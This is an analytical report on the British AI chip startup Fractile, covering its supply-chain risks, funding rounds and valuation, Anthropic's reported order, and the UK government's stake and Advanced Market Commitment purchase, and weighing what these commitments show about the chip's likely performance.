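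Custom memory also makes Fractile more dependent on its supplier than HBM would. HBM follows a published standard, so a chip designer can switch suppliers with some extra work. Fractile's DRAM has to match its logic die contact by contact, so a stack from another company will not fit. If the supplier runs late or has poor yields, redesigning the memory for a different factory could take a year.

Bonding could also become a bottleneck, because Fractile's rivals are turning to stacked DRAM too, and makers of server processors use similar machines to add cache. A small company could have to wait for bonding capacity, just as Goodwin expected startups that copy Nvidia to wait for new processes. d-Matrix reduced this risk by choosing a coarser connection that packaging firms already produce in volume. Fractile has not disclosed whether it did the same.

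Avoiding HBM probably helps Fractile make a small first batch, for which it can reserve capacity in advance. At large volumes, it avoids an industry-wide shortage but depends on a few suppliers of its own. Signed supply agreements would remove much of the uncertainty about supply, but Fractile has not announced any.

### What Britain can and cannot do

Most of Fractile's own work can take place in Britain. Engineers in London and Bristol can design the circuits, write the compiler, debug the first chips and assemble them into servers and racks. Bristol suits this work because chip designers have worked there since the 1970s. For early deliveries of a few dozen racks, Fractile could do the final assembly and testing itself at the planned facility.

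Britain has no factory for advanced logic or DRAM, and no plant that bonds the two in large volumes. Nexithon Technologies points out that the Bristol site does not give Fractile a volume manufacturing line. The wafers for Fractile's chip will almost certainly come from Asia or the United States, and the bonding will probably happen near where one of the two dies is made.

This limits one of the government's reasons for investing. The Cabinet Office expects the investment to help reduce "dependence on fragile overseas supply chains". A British designer would give the country more choice over which chips it buys, and would keep skilled jobs and some of the profits at home. But a crisis that stopped shipments from Taiwan could cut off Fractile's chips along with Nvidia's. Fractile might even recover more slowly, because it could not buy replacements for its custom DRAM on the open market.

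## Orders and investments, and what they show

Investors have put close to $1 billion into Fractile, nearly all of it in 2026. The AI developer Anthropic and the British government are prospective customers for its chip, which hasn't been made yet. Some of these backers have probably seen unpublished test results. But most of them could sensibly commit money even if they thought the chip would probably fail, so the sums are weaker evidence of its performance than they look.

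### From $1 billion to $7 billion in six months

| Date | Amount raised | Reported valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024, seed round | $15 million | No figure | NATO Innovation Fund, Oxford Science Enterprises, Kindred Capital, Cocoa VC and others |
| May 2026, Series B | $220 million | About $1 billion | Led by Accel, Founders Fund and Factorial Funds |
| November 2026, Series C | $720 million | $7 billion | Led by Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed and Redpoint |

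Fractile had raised about £27 million by early 2026, according to Quinn in the technology site DIGIT. It raised more than 25 times that amount over the rest of the year.

Stanciuc reports that the $7 billion valuation comes from people familiar with the deal who spoke to the *Financial Times*. The $720 million figure comes from Goodwin, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). Both numbers fit the government's description of a round worth over £500 million and a company worth over £5 billion. *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* gives the valuation as post-money, meaning it includes the new cash. The investors in this round therefore bought roughly a tenth of the company, and the rest was worth about $6.3 billion.

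*Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that by August Fractile was seeking about $600 million at a valuation of $6.5 billion before the new cash. Dina attributes the jump in valuation to an agreement to supply Anthropic. No new public measurements explain it, though investors may have learned more in private.

Some investors probably paid less than the headline price, since Bloomberg's sources said part of the money would come in at a lower valuation. Late-stage investors also usually get preferred shares, which repay them before the founders and staff if someone buys the company cheaply. Fractile's terms are private, but such protection makes a high valuation easier for investors to accept.

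### The two public investors

Sovereign AI is the government's venture capital fund for British AI companies. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, an analysis by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the fund buys shares directly, alongside private investors and on commercial terms, so taxpayers gain if a company does well. The British Business Bank, the state's economic development bank, typically puts money into investment funds that then choose the companies, but the Cabinet Office lists the bank itself as a backer of Fractile.

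The government's stated reasons are mostly economic. Ministers complain that other countries have too often turned British research into products, and they want more of the jobs, expertise and profits to stay in Britain. The bank's money is meant to help Fractile grow in the UK. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026), an announcement about another chip company, states that 5% of a trillion-dollar market would bring the country $50 billion in revenue.

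Neither investor appears to have published how much it paid for its stake in Fractile. Shortly before the deal, the *Telegraph* reported that Sovereign AI was investing hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*. Other figures make that doubtful. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) puts the whole fund at £500 million. Sovereign AI advertises more than £600 million, with individual investments of about £1 million to £10 million. Even £200 million would be well over a third of the round, yet Sovereign AI was not among the four lead investors.

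A government tally from December also points to a smaller sum. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) adds up public support for computing hardware since June. Its list includes over £140 million in purchases, £48 million for skills and £35 million for research, as well as stakes in Fractile and at least three other companies. If the £300 million covers everything on the list, only about £75 million remains for all the stakes. The government may have counted differently, but a Fractile investment in the hundreds of millions would be hard to reconcile with this total.

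At a valuation of £5.2 billion, £10 million buys about 0.2% of Fractile and £200 million buys about 4%. With the smaller stake, the state would have almost no influence over the company and would gain little from its success except through jobs and taxes.

### Anthropic's reported order

In 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks to buy Fractile's chips once they became available the next year, citing two people who had spoken to Fractile's leaders. Two later reports differ on how far the talks got.

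Bloomberg reported in August that Fractile had reached an initial agreement to sell Anthropic roughly $250 million of chips, for use from 2027, and hoped to expand the contract later. In November the *Financial Times* reported only that Anthropic had expressed interest in becoming an early customer. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources. Fractile and Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg, and neither appears to have confirmed an order since.

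Both reports could be accurate. Companies often sign a letter that sets out a quantity and a price but binds neither side until the product passes agreed tests. One source could fairly call such a letter an initial agreement and another an expression of interest. The deal may also have shrunk or stalled after August, or Bloomberg's sources may have made it sound firmer than it was while Fractile was raising money. Until either company publishes terms, the $250 million is best treated as a plan.

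If Anthropic's order is firm, it is the most informative of the commitments. Anthropic knows what it costs to run large models on Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, and its engineers can tell whether a simulation of Fractile's chip uses realistic models and context lengths. Anthropic would also have little use for a chip that was fast only in a demonstration.

But Anthropic has other reasons to sign. The Information points out that deals like this one would give Anthropic more leverage with its existing suppliers as its spending on servers and chips heads for tens of billions of dollars a year. At $25 billion a year, a 1% discount from those suppliers would save $250 million, the value of the whole reported order. A credible threat to buy elsewhere is enough to give Anthropic that leverage. Anthropic could also want an early place in the queue in case the chip works, which is worth paying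 for even at poor odds, especially if it can withdraw when the chip falls short.

The $250 million order shows that Anthropic and Fractile were discussing more than samples, since a few evaluation boards would not cost that much. An order of that size depends on Fractile being able to manufacture in volume, though not necessarily within 2027.

### The Advanced Market Commitment

On 6 December 2026 the British government announced contracts worth £146.8 million with Fractile and two other British companies, OLIX and Lumai. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) calls this an Advanced Market Commitment, a promise to buy a product that is not ready yet. Goodwin confirmed Fractile's part in the same announcement.

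The three companies are developing different technologies. OLIX, which James Dacombe founded in London in 2024, is designing a family of inference chips that each handle one part of a model's work. It raised $220 million in early 2026 and another nine-figure sum that summer, when Sovereign AI bought a stake. Sovereign AI (2026) says OLIX is designing almost every part of its system. Lumai, a University of Oxford spin-out, computes with light instead of electrons and is supplying servers called Iris.

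The hardware will go into the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free use of large computers. It currently has machines in Bristol and Cambridge. The government is adding a £750 million supercomputer that combines several kinds of chip, and DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a call for organisations to host it, sets out the budget:

- £150 million for the Advanced Market Commitment
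- £250 million for a later purchase of specialised hardware
- £350 million for established suppliers' hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure

The government has not disclosed how it will divide the £146.8 million, according to Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026). An equal split would give each company about £49 million, but nothing suggests that the contracts are equal. Delivery dates for Fractile's hardware are not public either. DSIT's call schedules the first phase of the supercomputer, which includes the hardware from this commitment, for early 2028, so Fractile could meet the timetable even if it delivered nothing to the project until the end of 2027. The site could also cause delays, since DSIT was still asking for expressions of interest in August 2026.

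The performance conditions are the most important missing detail. The government first proposed the commitment in November 2025, offering up to £100 million. The purchase was subject to due diligence, according to a letter published by UK Parliament (2025), and in a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) the government promised to buy products "once they reach a high performance benchmark". No public document gives the benchmark, which could be speed per user, output per megawatt or something easier to meet. The December announcement does not mention a benchmark.

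If the condition stays in the contracts, the government will pay only for hardware that works. That protects taxpayers, but it also lets officials sign without being confident in the chip. If Fractile gets much of the money in advance, the contract is riskier for the government but better evidence that officials were impressed by what they saw.

Fractile may also have won its contract partly because it is British. The June hardware plan did not require the chips to come from UK companies, as Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* points out, but the government did promise to spend £150 million on "novel chips from innovative startups and British firms". RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) found that phrase ambiguous, but concluded that the government had at least tilted the competition towards British companies. All three winners are British, and the Cabinet Office now lists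 the contracts under "Buying British". Without a list of the bidders, it is unclear whether officials picked the best three of many designs from around the world or the three most promising British ones, so the choice is weak evidence that Fractile's design is better than d-Matrix's or Cerebras's.

### What the backers may know

Investors who put hundreds of millions of dollars into a chip company normally ask to see its simulations, test-chip measurements and supplier agreements, usually with help from outside engineers. Fractile could have shown them the specifications that it keeps from the public. With that many reviews, someone would probably have found an obvious flaw, such as a stack that would overheat at its intended speed. The investments therefore make it more likely that the design is technically credible and that Fractile has at least some results to support it.

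Investment in Fractile is weak evidence that its chip will succeed, because venture investors can lose all their money on most companies and still profit overall from one. Suppose an investor thinks Fractile has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $100 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. The company's expected value is then $10 billion, so the investor could pay the November price of $7 billion and still have some margin for years of waiting and for the new shares Fractile will have to sell.

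Some backers may also be hedging. CapitalG belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and a stake in Fractile would gain value if stacked DRAM proved better than the design of Google's own chips. Anthropic has a similar reason to use several suppliers, and the government ordered from three companies with different designs. Each of these decisions makes sense even if the investor or buyer doesn't know which design will win.

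The commitments also depend on one another, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements. Dina links the higher valuation to the Anthropic agreement. Sovereign AI advertises that it matches the terms of private investors, so its participation adds little evidence that the price is right. Travers Smith describes government orders as a sign of quality for other investors. City AM's *Fractile lands $220m as ministers hail ‘vote of confidence’ in UK AI* reports that in May, before the government had a stake, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called Fractile's private funding "a strong vote of confidence in British AI". If everyone relied partly on Anthropic's engineers, a mistake by those engineers would affect every commitment.

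### The state as investor and customer

The best case for public orders is that chip companies have to pay for engineering, manufacturing and software before any customer can try the product, and customers hesitate to buy a product nobody has used. DSIT's hardware plan argues that an early government order solves both problems by providing revenue and a working installation that other buyers can inspect. Britain also needs the computers. The contracts take up about a fifth of the budget for the new supercomputer, which will also have a core of established hardware, so researchers should still have a useful machine if one of the new designs fails.

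There is also a strategic argument. *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race* (Koopman, 2026) quotes Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, as saying that countries controlling AI hardware "will hold the keys to the future".

The state is now both an investor in Fractile and a customer, though the company has never sold a product. The state's order makes its own shares more valuable, and rejecting the hardware would make them less so. Different officials may handle the investment and the order, but Narayan, the AI minister, has publicly championed both. The double role is deliberate, since under the hardware plan Sovereign AI is supposed to build a pipeline of companies whose technology goes into public computers. The government has presented Fractile as a national success, so it would find it awkward to announce that the chip had missed its benchmark.

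Fractile's recent success also weakens the economic case. The 2025 statement promised help for start-ups that "currently struggle to get off the ground without investment". That described Fractile fairly when it had about £27 million. By the time the government awarded the contracts, Fractile had raised over £700 million, and an equal share of the order would add only about 7% to that. OLIX is worth more than $1 billion and also has little trouble finding investors. Judging by its public profile, Lumai fits the argument better.

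Much of the profit may also leave the country, because all four firms that led the November round are American. If Fractile becomes very valuable, a large part of the gain will go to their clients. The government's hope of keeping the rewards in the country depends more on where Fractile employs people than on who owns it. Ministers expect the three contracts to create about 450 jobs in total, or one for every £326,000 of orders, though the government also gets hardware for that money.

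The government's order is easier to defend than its stake. Private investors were plainly willing to buy Fractile's shares, and a small public holding changes little. In a government installation, people outside the company run the system on work the company did not choose, and Fractile can't buy that with its new cash. In its call for a host site, DSIT asks applicants how they would install, integrate and test the new hardware and solve technical problems with its suppliers, so officials evidently expect some trouble.

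How useful that experience is to others depends on what is published. The government could release the benchmark, Fractile's share of the money and the test results without revealing how the chip works. It already has places to run such tests. The Scaling Inference Lab, supported by the state research agency ARIA, is running real workloads on British hardware, and the government is spending £9.8 million on a machine at Durham University where British companies can demonstrate their hardware to customers and investors. Neither the lab nor the university has published a result for a Fractile chip.
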